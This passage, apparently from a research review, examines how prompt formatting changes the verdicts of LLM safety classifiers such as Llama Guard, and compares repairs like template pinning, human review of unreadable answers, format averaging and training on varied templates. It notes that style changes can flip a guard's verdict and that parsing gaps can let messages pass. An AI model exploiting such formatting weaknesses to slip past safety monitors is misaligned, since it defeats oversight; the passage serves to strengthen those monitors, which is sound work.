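- the decoding settings
- the policy for ordering the items
- the number of prompt variants
- the rule for combining the results

They distinguish rerunning the same template, which tests whether a result is repeatable, from changing the wording or order, which tests whether the measurement is robust. If a ranking reverses under reasonable changes, they want researchers to report the reversal instead of choosing one order. For hosted models, they also want the date of access and an exact version identifier reported, since the weights, system prompt or filters can change under the same product name. Much of this would also fit on a Judge Card.

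Ulurmak and Kurban caution that evidence of format sensitivity from capability benchmarks, such as the work of Sclar and colleagues, gives safety researchers "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect". This caution applies most to separators, because nearly all the controlled experiments on them used tasks other than safety classification. It applies less to answer letters, policy layout and writing style, which researchers have tested directly on safety judges.

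### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning the template | Documented corrections of faulty prompts | A little engineering time |
| Sending unreadable answers to review | Measured rates of unreadable answers; no test of the repair itself | Reviewers' time |
| Averaging over formats | Experiments, mostly outside safety | Several model calls per message |
| Training on varied templates | Mixed results | Data, training and renewed testing |

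Pinning the template means storing the exact template, tokenizer and library versions together and changing them only after a test. This repair requires the least work and prevents the best-documented faults, such as those in the Llama Guard prompts. The classifier remains just as sensitive to formatting, so a user's change of style can still alter the verdict. Pinning a faulty template also preserves the fault, so the token comparison comes first.

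Sending unreadable answers to human reviewers is almost as simple, and it prevents software from passing a message just because the classifier's answer lacks the word "unsafe". But it can create too much work. At the 3.5 percent rate that Alderete and colleagues measured on ToxicChat, one million messages a day would produce 35,000 reviews, more than the reviewers in the earlier example could handle. The software could first query the model again or compare its scores for the two labels.

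Results should also report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. One of Messing's prompts for a multiple-choice test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. Counting them as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 percent. An engineer might then try to retrain the model instead of restoring the missing instruction.

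Averaging over formats can reduce the error from any one of them, just as averaging over label orders reduces a letter preference. On AILuminate, Messing projected that three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error of the overall score by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. In the data on human votes, averaging five prompts and three judges raised agreement with people from 67.0 to 72.5 percent when the judges gave scores, and from 68.3 to 69.6 percent when they picked a winner. Those gains combine the effects of prompts and judges, so averaging over prompts alone might achieve less.

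An operator could limit the number of extra calls by averaging across formats only for messages that score near the threshold. If 5 percent of messages fall there and each gets three extra calls, total calls rise by 15 percent. This would miss confident verdicts that depend on the format. Weng and colleagues found flips on clear cases, which suggests that such verdicts exist.

Of the four repairs, only training on varied formats aims to make the model itself less sensitive to formatting. The evidence for it is mixed. Training reduced sensitivity to label words in Martin and Roger's work, but not to separators in Su and colleagues' work, and it only partly reduced sensitivity to paraphrases in Pinneri and Louizos's. It also requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and the operator must test again that the model still responds to policy changes. Training makes most sense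 for a guard's developer, whose work can benefit many users. An operator would do better to start with the pinned template and a rule for unreadable answers, and add averaging only if the test shows that verdicts still differ too often across valid formats.
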